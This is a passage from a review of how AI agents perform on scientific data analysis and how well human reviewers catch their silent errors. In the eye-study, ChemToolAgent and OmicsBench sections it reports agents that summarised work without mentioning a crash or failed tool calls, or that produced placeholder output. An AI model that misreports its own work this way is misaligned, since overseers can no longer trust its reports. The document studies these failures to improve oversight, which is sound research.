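The differences between steps may persist even as the scores change. The models averaged 70.4% on normalization, which here means adjusting the measurements so that cells can be compared. Standard software exists for this step. The models averaged 34.9% on identifying cell types and 27.0% on differential expression, which means finding genes whose activity differs between groups of cells. These two steps require more judgement, such as deciding which cells to include and which statistical test to use.

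Opus 4.6 scored 61.1% on quality control, 82.4% on normalization, 55.4% on dimensionality reduction, 52.7% on clustering, 48.2% on identifying cell types and 41.4% on differential expression. If an analysis needed all six steps and errors were independent, the chance of getting every step right would be about 3%, the product of the six scores. If the errors overlapped as much as possible, the chance would be 41%, the score of the weakest step.

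This is only an illustration, because the problems come from different datasets and a slightly wrong clustering doesn't always change the final answer. But the range is so wide that a scientist can't tell from scores on single steps how often the whole analysis will be right.

Accuracy also varied with the platform that produced the data. Opus 4.6 got 74.6% of problems right on CSGenetics data and 42.0% on MissionBio data. Workman and colleagues suggest that models do worse on platforms that appear less often in public documentation. That may explain the low MissionBio scores, but accuracy was also well below the CSGenetics level on Chromium and Illumina, the platforms they describe as dominating public repositories.

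If an agent makes more errors on one platform's data than on another's, the merged dataset may show a difference between platforms that looks biological but comes from the processing.

### What failed scientific analyses look like

A score of 52.8% doesn't show how many of the wrong answers came with a warning. *OmicsBench* (2026), a benchmark from October, comes closer because it classifies the failures. It has agents work over many turns on bioinformatics tasks the size of a whole research study.

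The most common failure was submitting far more or far fewer results than the task required, which made up 25% to 71% of classified failures, depending on the combination of model and software. xAI's Grok 4.3 wrote no answer in 13% of its classified failures, compared with at most 5% for any other combination. It produced synthetic or placeholder output in 20%, compared with at most 7% for the others.

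In one recurring error, the agent returned a fixed number of top genes for every group, regardless of how many met the task's criterion. In another, it tested only candidate genes it had listed itself, when the task called for testing the whole dataset. Both errors are hard to spot from the output because they produce a plausible list of real genes.

This fits the DS-STAR audit, where wrong scope or selection was also the largest category, although the two teams defined their categories differently. Agents seem to go wrong more often in deciding what to include than in doing the arithmetic. For data integration, that would mean paying particular attention to which records an agent kept or left out.

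Stronger models also make silent errors. *ScienceIDE* (2026) reviews 358 attempts by Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's Astra at 85 tasks taken from scientific software; 125 of the attempts failed. The kinds of failure are more informative than the failure rate because the tasks test programming and are deliberately difficult, and another AI model helped with the review.

In one task, both models wrote code that ran but left out a rule for when a simulation should keep its previous time step. In nine failed attempts across three tasks involving PLUTO, a simulation program, the agents replaced a natural logarithm with a base-10 logarithm in a routine they hadn't been asked to fix. The natural logarithm of a number is about 2.3 times its base-10 logarithm, so this mistake is similar to a unit error. In one of these tasks, the agents compared repeated runs of their own code, but both right and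 wrong repairs passed this check because code with the wrong logarithm gives the same wrong answer every time.

### The same error in six separate runs

The nine PLUTO attempts suggest that an agent's errors may repeat from one run to the next. *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026), by researchers at University College London and Moorfields Eye Hospital, provides direct evidence of this from clinical data.

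The researchers took a published study of 7,802 patients with neovascular age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease. The study's data and analysis code are public. Between February and July 2026, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 work on the data in 27 separate sessions, using three versions of Claude: Chat, which is conversational; Code, which runs programs on the user's computer; and Cowork, which has the most autonomy. In nine sessions, the agent only proposed research questions. In another nine, it got the study's aims and had to plan and run the analysis. In the last nine, it got a detailed plan to carry out.

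One outcome was the time until an eye could read at least 70 letters on a standard chart. The published analysis included 5,978 eyes for this outcome. When the agent was given only the aims, all six Chat and Code runs included 5,794 eyes, 184 too few, because the agent had used "greater than" instead of "greater than or equal to". One of the three Cowork runs also included 5,794 eyes.

A scientist who repeated the analysis would probably have got the same number again and felt reassured. The error was also hard to see in the results, because leaving out 3% of the eyes barely changed the main estimates, which in most of these runs were very close to the published ones. But the excluded eyes all shared a feature, so the same mistake could bias the results in another dataset.

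The detailed plan mostly fixed this problem, but in several runs the agent made a different error. It included the number of injections in a statistical model, even though the plan included an instruction to leave it out and the reason for doing so. The main result was a hazard ratio, which here measures how much faster eyes with better starting vision reached the 70-letter mark. The published value was 1.43. Of the eight runs that finished with these expert instructions, four came close to this value and four were clearly wrong, with values between 1.22 and 1.26.

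One of those four runs had a further error that made its model look better. The agent split the patients' follow-up into 83,088 rows, compared with 35,949 in the published analysis. This raised the concordance, a measure of how well a model ranks patients by outcome, from 0.749 to 0.867. In the same run, eyes with better starting vision seemed to keep good vision for a shorter time, which reversed another finding. In its written summary, the agent called this a paradox and didn't treat it as a sign of an error.

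Only one of the 18 analysis runs failed completely. In another, the program crashed. The agent fixed it, then summarized the corrected run without mentioning the crash.

The quality of the agent's plan did not predict the quality of its code. Among the runs where the agent had to write its own plan, the one with the least specific plan selected the patients most accurately, while two of the best plans led to some of the worst analyses. With nine runs this could be chance, but it is a reason to be wary of approving an analysis after reading only the plan.

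The study tested one model on one dataset that had already been cleaned, so it covers the work done after data integration. An agent that also had to merge the clinic's raw records would have had more opportunities to make mistakes.

### How one small mistake carries forward

In drug research, a wrong answer often determines the next step. *An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake* (Mukherjee, 2026) opens with a chemistry agent that had to find out whether a molecule had a known side effect on the liver and bile system. *ChemToolAgent* (Yu, Baker and colleagues, 2024) documents a case with the same question and shows each step of the agent's reasoning. The model was GPT-4o, which is now very old.

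1. The question gave the molecule as a SMILES string, a standard way of writing a chemical structure as text. The agent sent it to a tool that predicts side effects, but typed the label "SMILES:" in front. The tool replied that the string was invalid.
2. The agent concluded that the string itself was faulty. It tried to repair it with a second tool, but made the same mistake and got the same error message.
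3. The agent then gave up on the structure and turned to a general AI tool. It asked about side effects for "a compound with both isothiazolone and sulfonamide-like structures". This describes a broad family of compounds, so the tool could no longer answer for the molecule in question.
4. The tool replied with general cautions about toxicity and recommended monitoring the liver.
5. The agent took this as evidence of a likely side effect and answered "Yes". The correct answer was "No".

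Two tools reported the first two errors, and deleting one word would have fixed the problem. The agent instead found another way to produce an answer, and its final "Yes" didn't mention the failed calls, which made the error silent. If a company had used that answer to screen compounds, it might have dropped the molecule, and no later experiment would have revealed the mistake.

This slip was rare. Yu and colleagues traced more than 99% of the 102 errors on the specialized chemistry tasks to the tools, mostly because the tools' predictions were wrong. But those errors carry forward in the same way, since an agent has little reason to doubt a wrong prediction in the right format. A data-integration pipeline can have both problems. For instance, if a unit converter rejects lab B's values, an agent might guess the unit from the size of the numbers and continue.

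### How often people make silent errors

Judging agents against perfection would make them look worse than they are, because ordinary software also makes silent errors. The best-known example in biology comes from Microsoft Excel, whose default settings used to turn some gene names into dates without warning. SEPT2 became 2 September, and MARCH1 became 1 March. The error affected the same few genes every time.

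In 2016, Mark Ziemann and colleagues searched the Excel files that accompany genomics papers and found such errors in about a fifth of the papers with gene lists. Biologists had by then known about the problem for more than ten years. A follow-up published in 2021 found them in about 31%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 42% from the DS-STAR audit, because a paper counted if it had even one altered gene name, and most of the affected papers' conclusions probably didn't depend on it. But they show that authors, reviewers and editors can all miss a visible error in a published table.

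Expert statistical work has similar problems. *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* found flaws in the published eye study that served as its answer key. Several variables violated an assumption of the statistical model, and the code didn't account for two eyes belonging to the same patient. The agent had repeated these omissions in its original runs. When later told to run diagnostic checks, it did so successfully in 17 of 18 runs.

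Human and machine errors may differ most in how they spread. Different people usually make different mistakes, so a second analyst has a fair chance of noticing what the first one missed. But thousands of laboratories that use the same model may all get the same boundary wrong, much as a spreadsheet program turned the same gene names into dates for thousands of biologists. Warnings didn't solve the spreadsheet problem, so in 2020 the committee that names human genes renamed genes such as SEPT2, which became SEPTIN2.

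## What do expert reviewers catch, and what do they miss?

Reviewers of an AI system's work catch most errors that show up when they compare a value with its source, but they miss most errors that only a targeted test or a precise definition would reveal. They are usually confident in their judgment when they miss these errors. These findings come mainly from studies of programmers and crowdworkers. There is less evidence on scientists reviewing data from their own field, though some of it is more encouraging.

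### Silent defects in an agent's code

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues asked 36 people to each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The researchers decided in advance what the agent would deliver. Its code was correct in two tasks, had an error that made a set of automatic checks fail in two others, and had a silent defect that passed the checks in the last two. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

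The participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was nearly the same whether or not they had fixed the defect.

The tasks dealt with things like class schedules and membership fees, but anyone who merges datasets would recognize several of the defects.

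| Task | What the faulty code did | Similar step in data integration | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts | Merged back-to-back classes as if they overlapped | Setting a boundary | 1 of 12 |
| Attendance | Dropped members from their second class | Removing duplicates | 3 of 12 |
| Equipment | Kept a machine's first listed reading, not its latest | Data fusion | 4 of 12 |
| Waitlist | Kept a member's first listed request, not the earliest | Data fusion | 5 of 11 |
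| Tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | Value normalization | 6 of 12 |
| Billing | Ignored refunds instead of subtracting them | Calculation | 9 of 12 |

Participants did worst on the boundary error, where the code used "less than or equal to" instead of "less than". Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the same kind of error in the eye study when it left out 184 eyes. With about 12 people per task, the catch rate for each error is rough, but the difference between 1 person and 9 is too large to ignore. An average catch rate therefore depends heavily on which errors the researchers planted.

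Dissanayake and colleagues traced each of the 71 cases from the first check to the repair. The billing task shows why a check can fail. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily reveal that the code ignored refunds, and a test with a cancelled charge wouldn't reveal it at all. A test with a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. The 43 misses break down as follows:

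- In 6 cases, the participant relied on the required automatic checks alone.
- In 23, the participant made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code.
- In 5, the participant tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered.
- In 5, the participant produced output that exposed the defect and didn't realize what it meant.
- In 4, the participant recognized the defect but didn't manage to fix it.

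Participants made at least one extra check in 65 cases and a relevant one in 40. They had evidence that revealed the defect in 35 cases, recognized it in 30 and repaired it in 26. They resolved two more defects without a targeted test.

In two-thirds of the misses (29 of 43), no one had yet tested a specific requirement. Telling reviewers to check more probably wouldn't help much, because they already made an extra check more than 90% of the time. Experienced programmers take similar shortcuts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) interviewed 17 developers who use agents regularly and found that some treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct.

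Reviewers can improve, however. Halfway through the experiment, participants saw how their first three solutions had turned out. They then resolved 18 of 35 silent defects, up from 10 of 36, though practice may explain part of this gain. Their confidence hardly changed, and they made extra checks no more often than before, but they aimed those checks better and read the results more accurately.

### Skill, time and a recent failure

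Better programmers resolved more of their silent defects. The seven advanced programmers resolved 57% (about 8 of 14), the 23 intermediate ones 39%, and the six beginners 17% (about 2 of 12). With so few defects in the advanced and beginner groups, the exact gap is uncertain. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, which suggests that subject knowledge matters more than familiarity with the tool.

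Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the defect, so this doesn't show that slower reviewers would find twice as many. Participants who resolved a defect also spent a larger share of the task not typing (62% against 43%), presumably because they were reading or thinking. Counting a reviewer's clicks and edits would therefore be a poor measure of how carefully they reviewed.

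A visible failure may make people more alert, but not for long. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with failed checks, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If it holds up, reviewers are most likely to miss an error after a long run of good output from an agent.

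A clearer display of the agent's work doesn't seem to solve the problem either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a display for reviewing a web-browsing agent that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, then tested it with 12 people. Participants found errors faster, but their accuracy barely changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident than with the old display. In an earlier round of the research, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable.

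The 39% is not an estimate of how many errors scientists would catch in their own data. Scientists would be better reviewers in some ways, because they know what values to expect and have more at stake than the participants, one of whom said the tasks felt too unimportant for much effort. But their job would also be harder. Each participant reviewed one function and had a written brief with every requirement, while a scientist may have a pipeline of many functions, hundreds of thousands of rows and requirements that nobody has written down. Four of the six tasks also began with faulty code, and people may look less closely when errors are rarer. The pattern of people checking often but rarely checking the right thing seems more likely to carry over than the percentage.

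### Checking values against their source

Reviewers of integrated data often compare a value with the document it came from. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of check with 2,784 crowdworkers in the United States. Each worker saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports and judged whether the value shown above each table, for a given year and category, was correct. The values were presented with the words "according to the AI", but the researchers had written them themselves and modelled the errors on ones that language models had made in the same task.

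How many errors people caught depended strongly on the type of error:

- They caught 82% of values with wrong digits, such as two digits swapped.
- They caught about 77% of values that came from the wrong year or the wrong category in the same table.
- They caught 31% of values that broke the definition they had been given, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen.

Workers could spot the first two types of error by checking the value against the table, but to spot the last type, they had to understand what should count as a company's emissions. Only 21% of workers accepted one correct value, because recognizing it as correct also required specific knowledge, in this case that companies can calculate emissions from purchased electricity in two ways.

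Across the seven scored tables, workers judged about two-thirds of the values correctly. Four of the seven values were wrong, so someone who rejected everything would have been right 57% of the time. Workers spent about as long on wrong values as on right ones (54 and 55 seconds), which suggests that wrong values didn't usually make them look harder.

Beck and colleagues also varied whether workers had to correct the values they rejected, whether the first three values were all right or all wrong, and whether the top 10% of workers earned a bonus.

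The bonus and the first three values made no meaningful difference. Workers who had to supply corrections rejected fewer values, both wrong and correct, so they let more errors through. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, but the difference wasn't significant after the researchers adjusted for workers' characteristics. The overall effect was small, although the paper's abstract presents the missed errors as a warning about cognitive shortcuts. A laboratory that worries more about accepting errors than about rejecting good data could still follow the researchers' suggestion to have one person flag values and another correct them.

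Workers with more favourable attitudes to AI accepted more wrong values and were less accurate overall. This fits automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough independent checking. The finding is only a correlation, and fewer than half the workers answered the attitude survey. But it gives a laboratory some reason not to leave the review of an agent's work entirely to the colleague most enthusiastic about it.

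The experiment can't measure automation bias, because every worker saw a suggested value. Some of the workers who accepted a wrong value might have picked the same one without the suggestion. The workers were also not experts, and an environmental accountant would surely have caught more than 31% of the definition errors.

### Should people judge before they see the machine's answer?

One way to limit automation bias is to ask people for their own answer first. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes how Duolingo, a language-learning company, did this when it relabelled sentences by what they reveal about the speaker. Annotators judged each sentence before anyone considered the model's output, and a senior expert later reviewed selected disagreements. The researchers chose this order because earlier research had found that a model's suggestions can shape human judgements,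 but they didn't test it against the opposite order.

Some experimental evidence supports the idea. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several ways of making people think before they rely on an AI's advice about meals, including one in which participants made their own decision before seeing the AI's suggestion. Taken together, these designs led participants to accept fewer wrong suggestions than when they were simply shown a suggestion and an explanation. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, so a laboratory that adopts this approach may meet some resistance.

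Judging first also lets reviewers find errors by checking where their labels disagree with the model's. Gemma's curators found errors in their own labels by comparing them with GPT-4o's, which they couldn't have done if they had only approved GPT-4o's suggestions. Beck and colleagues also cite an older study of grammatical labelling, in which people who corrected machine suggestions made more systematic errors, which don't average out, than people who worked from scratch.

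The drawback is that a person who answers every question first saves no time on that part of the work. *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* (Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues) proposes a compromise for medical reviews that normally have two people extract the same data. An AI tool would replace one of them and work separately from the other, and a second person would settle any differences. This wouldn't catch an error that the person and the tool both made, but two people can also make the same error.

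### Trials of AI-assisted data extraction

The closest controlled evidence on scientific curation comes from systematic reviews, which combine the published research on a question. Reviewers copy details such as patient numbers, doses and outcomes from papers into a table, much as a curator would.

*Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of extracting data in six ongoing systematic reviews. Either Anthropic's Claude extracted the data and a person verified them, or people did all the work. Adjudicators who didn't know which method had produced which data then compared the results.

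The AI-assisted method got 9.0% of data items wrong and the human-only method 11.0%. Major errors were about equally common, at 2.5% and 2.7%. Missed items were the most common error with both methods. AI assistance saved a median of 41 minutes per study.

This is good news for human review of AI output. Automation bias, the tendency to accept whatever the AI extracts, could have made the AI-assisted results clearly worse, but it didn't. The person verifying the data still let through about one wrong item in every eleven. The study used Claude 2.1, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now several generations old. Newer models probably make fewer errors, though the remaining ones may be harder to spot. Gartlehner and colleagues also note that classifying errors took subjective judgement and that it was difficult to record time consistently.

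Two smaller pilots found similar benefits. In *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* (2025), two medical researchers each completed 360 extraction tasks, half of them with output from an AI model called LEADS. Their accuracy was 85% with the model and 80% without it, and they took an average of 83 seconds per task with it and 114 without. In *Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models*, two participants, who each worked on only ten papers, also did better when they corrected an AI's extractions than when they started from scratch.

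Manual data extraction is therefore a weaker standard than one might assume. In both the main trial and the LEADS pilot, people working without AI got at least one item in ten wrong. A laboratory deciding whether to use an agent should compare the error rate of the reviewed output with its own manual error rate, which few laboratories have measured.

### What a domain scientist noticed in the Superfund data

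The trials report how many errors people missed, but not what experts had to know to find the others. Seto (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Reproducible Human-in-the-Loop Environmental Health Research*, describes this for one project. Superfund is the US programme for cleaning up heavily contaminated sites. Seto, a professor of environmental health, wanted to know where a family of nitrogen-containing chemicals threatened human health. He used Claude Sonnet 5 to filter the government's records, merge them with other sources and analyse the results. He ran the generated code separately and found three silent errors:

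1. The code covered only Alaska, Idaho, Oregon and Washington. Seto had asked for results from that region, but he also needed the whole country.
2. The agent interpreted "nitrogenous organic chemicals" more broadly than he intended. He replaced the phrase with a list of 15 registry numbers, each of which identifies exactly one chemical.
3. The agent grouped the wrong things. Seto wanted to find sites with similar mixtures of chemicals, but the source file had a separate row for each chemical in each medium, such as soil or groundwater. A site with benzidine in both therefore counted twice.

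Seto noticed the third error because the number of clustered sites didn't match the 181 he had already counted. The agent missed the error, finished the analysis and drew summary figures from the flawed groups.

To find these errors, Seto had to know which chemicals belonged together, what one row of the file represented and how to read the code. A toxicologist who didn't know the file's structure might have accepted the groups, while a programmer could have fixed the row structure without questioning the list of chemicals. Finding a fourth error took none of this knowledge, because the code for an interactive map used outdated settings and failed to run.

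This is one researcher's account, with no independent count of the errors he missed. In at least one place in the published work, an omission would be hard to notice. Seto filtered a national list of priority substances for his 15 chemicals, and the resulting table has 13. The other two may not be on the list, or they may be listed with registry numbers in a different format, which the filter would miss without warning.

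### Who caught which error in the X-ray experiments

A second scientific case is documented in much more detail. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments at Brookhaven National Laboratory in which one scientist and a team of Claude Opus 4.8 agents mapped films of tiny crystals. A lead agent passed work to others that operated the instrument, analysed the data, chose the next measurement and drew plots. The researchers kept every message and later used another AI model to work out who had introduced, caught and fixed each error.

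The logs from the three experiments contain 392 corrections. The scientist caught the error first in 57 of them (20%, 9% and 18% in the respective experiments). The agents caught nearly all the rest, including many of their own mistakes.

The scientist mostly noticed results that made no physical sense. In one plot, the measurement positions lay on a 0.05 mm grid, although the minimum step should have been 0.01 mm. The lead agent had confirmed the setting, but an error in the program that chose the positions stopped it from taking effect. The scientist also noticed that the software had assigned orientations to places with no valid signal, and that the measurements had drifted towards the wrong type of crystal packing.

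Agents also caught 19 of the 21 errors attributed to the scientist in the logs. In one case, the scientist pointed the team to the wrong data folder. In another, the scientist gave a value that was wrong by a factor of ten, which closely resembles a unit error, and the lead agent flagged it during the conversation.

The scientist's share of the corrections, 57 of 392, may understate their contribution because the count treats all corrections equally. An agent fixing its own typing error counts as much as a scientist saving hours of measurements, and more than a third of the corrections only cleared up a mistaken statement, with nothing to repair. The logs also include only errors that somebody caught, so the number that both the scientist and the agents missed is unknown. Because they cover one scientist and one type of experiment, the logs are better evidence of which errors people and agents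 notice than of how often they notice them.

### Which errors people can see

The table sorts errors roughly from most to least visible to someone looking at the finished data, with the closest evidence on how often people catch them.

| Kind of error | Example from the two-laboratory dataset | Evidence on reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible value | A negative IC50 | No catch rate in these studies |
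| Implausible value | A pIC50 of 10.3, which few real compounds reach | Examples in the X-ray logs, but no catch rate |
| Plausible wrong value | The IC50 of a neighbouring compound | About 77%, with the source on the same screen (Beck and colleagues) |
| Missing record | Lab B's result replaced by a blank | 3 of 12 in the attendance task (Dissanayake and colleagues) |
| Wrong definition | Two forms of a drug counted as one compound | 31% (Beck and colleagues) |

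The evidence covers plausible wrong values best, but the 77% catch rate applies only when the reviewer looks at the source. Reviewers who read only the merged table have nothing to compare the values with and would probably catch far fewer errors. There is no catch rate for impossible values, but this matters less because simple rules can reject them before a person sees the data.

Missing records are the largest gap in expert review, and they are common in AI extraction. *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (2025) found that the values language models extracted for medical meta-analyses were usually right, but that the models often left out key information. In *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a health economics case from August 2026, an average of 13% of the AI's extractions were incorrect, 5% were incomplete and 8% were missing, so missing and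 incomplete items made up about half of the errors.

Reviewers usually check each value in a table against its source, a method badly suited to finding such gaps. It can catch wrong values and invented ones, which made up 4% of the data that Helms Andersen and colleagues' two AI tools extracted. But neither this method nor checking a random sample of the finished records, however large, can reveal missing values. To find those, the reviewer has to start from the source and look for values that should be in the table, or know the expected total, as Seto did.

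Wrong definitions are also hard to catch, because every value may match its source exactly and still not be the value the scientist needs. In the cancer example, a reviewer couldn't tell from the values in the "Country" column whether they recorded where patients were born or where they were treated, since both are real countries.

### The case for keeping people in the process

Given these weaknesses, human review may sometimes be mostly a formality. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues warn that showing people a list of an agent's steps can create an "illusion of accountability". They also cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people and AI working together did worse, on average, than whichever was better alone. The combination did better where people alone outperformed the AI. Seto cites other reviews that favour combining people and AI for complex, high-stakes work.

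The strongest argument for human review is that people have information that isn't in the files, such as what "NA" means in a hospital's records or whether to treat a drug and its salt as the same substance. A better model might identify when this information is missing, but a person would still have to provide it.

People can also change their minds about what they want from a dataset as they see it take shape. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that users' ideas of a correct answer were often subjective and shifted while the agent worked, and they expect human review to remain important for this reason even as models improve. In the X-ray experiments, for example, the scientist noticed an extra peak in one measurement that nobody had expected, so no check written beforehand could have included it. When the scientist asked about the peak, the analysis agent confirmed that it was real,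 and the team then used it to decide where to measure next.

Direct evidence also shows that expert review can improve integrated scientific data. In the chronic-disease consortium, human review removed about two-thirds of GPT-4o's incorrect item matches, though the proportion varied between projects. These reviewers had an advantage over Dissanayake and colleagues' programmers because they could compare each question directly with the standard wording.

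People therefore seem to review best when they have something definite to compare the agent's work with, such as a source document, an expected count or a precise list. Experts can often provide this before the agent starts. Seto's list of registry numbers took chemical knowledge to write, but a program could then apply it to every record without the fatigue or overconfidence that can affect human reviewers.

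## How many records must people check, and which ones?

If an expert checks 300 randomly chosen records and finds no errors, about 1% of the dataset could still be wrong, which is 10,000 records in a dataset of a million. Experts usually learn more from the same effort by checking a few records from every source and every rare category, and reading the rules the agent applied to all records. Models can help find doubtful records, but they tend to miss errors they made with high confidence.

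### What a clean sample proves

Let p be the share of records that are wrong, and n the number of randomly chosen records that a reviewer checks. Each record is correct with probability 1 − p, so the chance that all n are correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual cut-off is the error rate at which a clean sample would turn up only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which leaves

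p ≈ 3/n

If a reviewer finds no errors in a random sample, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about three divided by the number of records checked, which statisticians call the rule of three. The bound is 1% for 300 records and 0.1% for 3,000. If the reviewer finds one error among the 300 records, the bound rises to about 1.6%. The size of the dataset hardly matters if the sample is a small part of it.

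Suppose a million records contain 1,000 errors, an error rate of 0.1%. A random sample of 300 records has a 26% chance of including at least one error (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.26). If reviewers notice only 39% of the errors they see, as in the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, their chance of finding any falls to about 11%. They would then have to check about 7,700 records for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

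The 3/n bound assumes that the reviewer recognizes every error. If the reviewer detects only 39% of errors, the upper bound on the error rate after 300 apparently clean records is 2.6%. For the boundary error that only 1 of 12 programmers fixed, a similar detection rate would raise it to about 12%. The bound also assumes that the records are chosen at random. The first 300 rows are not a random sample, and they often come from a single file. The bound applies only to the version of the dataset that the reviewer checked, so if the agent reruns the pipeline with new code, the old sample provides little evidence about the new table.

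Finding no errors in a small sample doesn't show that errors are rare. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated meta-analysis of research on human-AI collaboration, an auditing agent rechecked the numbers that another agent had extracted from 30 papers and found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes. By the rule of three, up to 10% of the full set of papers could still contain such an error, even if the auditor caught every error in the sample. The researchers also checked 30 papers at each step themselves, which they describe as a sanity check, not a formal reliability study.

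### One bad file among 200

Suppose the million records come from 200 source files of equal size, and the agent converted all 5,000 values in one file wrongly. A random sample of 300 records misses the bad file 22% of the time. Sampling one record from each file takes 200 checks and is certain to include a wrong value. The advantage is greater for a smaller bad file. If it holds only 500 records, the random sample misses it 86% of the time.

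In stratified sampling, reviewers divide the data into groups and check some records from each. The useful groups are those whose records could share a systematic error, such as source files, units, instruments, conversion rules and rare categories. If an error affects the whole group, checking one record can reveal it. If it affects only a tenth of the group, the reviewer needs to check about 30 records for a 95% chance of finding at least one affected record.

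A reviewer can look at a wrong value without noticing the error, and checking more records from the same file may not help much. If a reviewer had an independent 39% chance of noticing each error, checking five records with errors would give a 92% chance of noticing at least one. But a reviewer who doesn't know that a laboratory reports in micromolar will probably miss the same mistake all five times. Showing the reviewer the laboratory's notes would help more than adding records.

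Checking a few records per category can expose a conversion that failed completely, but it can't establish a low error rate. If a reviewer spreads 300 checks evenly over ten categories, each gets 30, and a category where the reviewer finds no errors could still have an error rate of up to 10%. To lower that limit to 1% in every category, the reviewer would need 3,000 checks.

Reviewers also need to weight their results by each group's share of the dataset. In the earlier cell line example, the agent mislabelled 2% of 900 common samples and 60% of 100 rare ones. A reviewer who checks 50 of each would expect to find 1 error among the common samples and 30 among the rare ones. That is 31% of the checked records, but the error rate for the whole dataset is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 60% = 7.8%.

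Rare categories need their own sample because a random sample of all records can miss them. In *Integrating artificial intelligence and manual curation to enhance bioassay annotations in ChEMBL* (Smit, Adasme and colleagues, 2026), the curators of ChEMBL, a public database of drug-discovery measurements, used a small trained classifier, not an agent, to sort about 1.17 million assays by purpose. They then labelled a random sample of 200 without seeing the classifier's answers. The sample kept the proportions of the two main assay types, but it contained no true case of "nucleic acid binding", a category the classifier assigned to about 1% of assays.

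In earlier tests, precision and recall for nucleic acid assays had both been at least 94%. The curators therefore drew another 50 assays that the classifier had placed in this category. Only 63% of the labels with a confidence score above 0.7 were right, and none of those with lower scores were. Smit and colleagues suspect that the training examples, many of them picked by hand, were too similar to one another. The extra sample shows how often the classifier is wrong when it uses this label. To find nucleic acid assays that it had put elsewhere, the curators would have had to search the other categories.

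Data quality varies as much between fields as between categories. In *From archive to resource* (2026), researchers curated 205 of Bayer's old studies by hand to obtain reference values. Measured against those values, an existing company database had a median recall of 98% across metadata fields but a mean of only 82%, so a minority of fields must have been very incomplete. A reviewer who checked only a few typical fields might miss the incomplete ones.

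### Choosing records by doubt, disagreement or consequence

A laboratory can also have people check the records most likely to be wrong. The simplest way to find them is to ask the model how sure it is. In *Can LLMs Reliably Annotate Bioassay Metadata to Improve Data Readiness?*, van Weesep, Tedoldi and colleagues (2026) had seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, label the format of 1,097 assays, for instance as cell-based or organism-based. High-confidence labels differed from the existing ChEMBL labels in at most 5% of cases. Medium-confidence labels differed in 33% of cases with one model and 100% with another, but the other five models never reported medium confidence.

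Confidence scores can rank records more finely, though imperfectly. Li and colleagues report that MetaHarmonizer's scores separate correct from wrong mappings with an AUC of 0.73 to 0.94. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct mapping scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. At 0.73, the wrong mapping would score higher about a quarter of the time.

Even a good ranking can leave many errors in the confident group because that group is so large. In ChEMBL, about 1.03 million of the classifier's labels had scores above 0.8. Accuracy was 87% in the highest score band, so this group probably contains at least 130,000 wrong labels. Only about 143,000 assays scored lower, so reviewing all of them might still miss half or more of the errors.

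Another sign of confidence is whether a model repeats its answer. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which models answered each question 50 times. On graduate-level science questions, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in about three-quarters of cases, and 48% of those repeated answers were wrong. The model dates from 2025 and exam questions aren't data records, so the 48% figure wouldn't carry over to data integration. But, as the eye study showed, asking again can't expose a mistake that the model makes every time.

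Comparing several models with each other, or a model with an existing label, gives people a short list of disagreements to check. In the assay study, only 43 of the 1,097 assays had a ChEMBL label that most models disagreed with. A senior curator reviewed 17 of these, agreed with the models immediately on 6, agreed on another 6 after reading the evidence they cited, and found their answer plausible on 4. Automation bias could explain some of the curator's changes of mind, but the list was clearly worth reviewing.

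In the remaining case, the curator agreed with ChEMBL's label. The assay used the malaria parasite. Several models correctly identified the parasite as a single-celled organism but still labelled the assay "cell-based", although the official definition puts single-celled organisms under "organism-based". The curator had at first overlooked the same rule in a yeast assay. If the person who labelled the malaria assay had also overlooked it, the models' labels would have matched the database and nobody would have checked the record.

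Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often this happens with two models. If the models wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, the share that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

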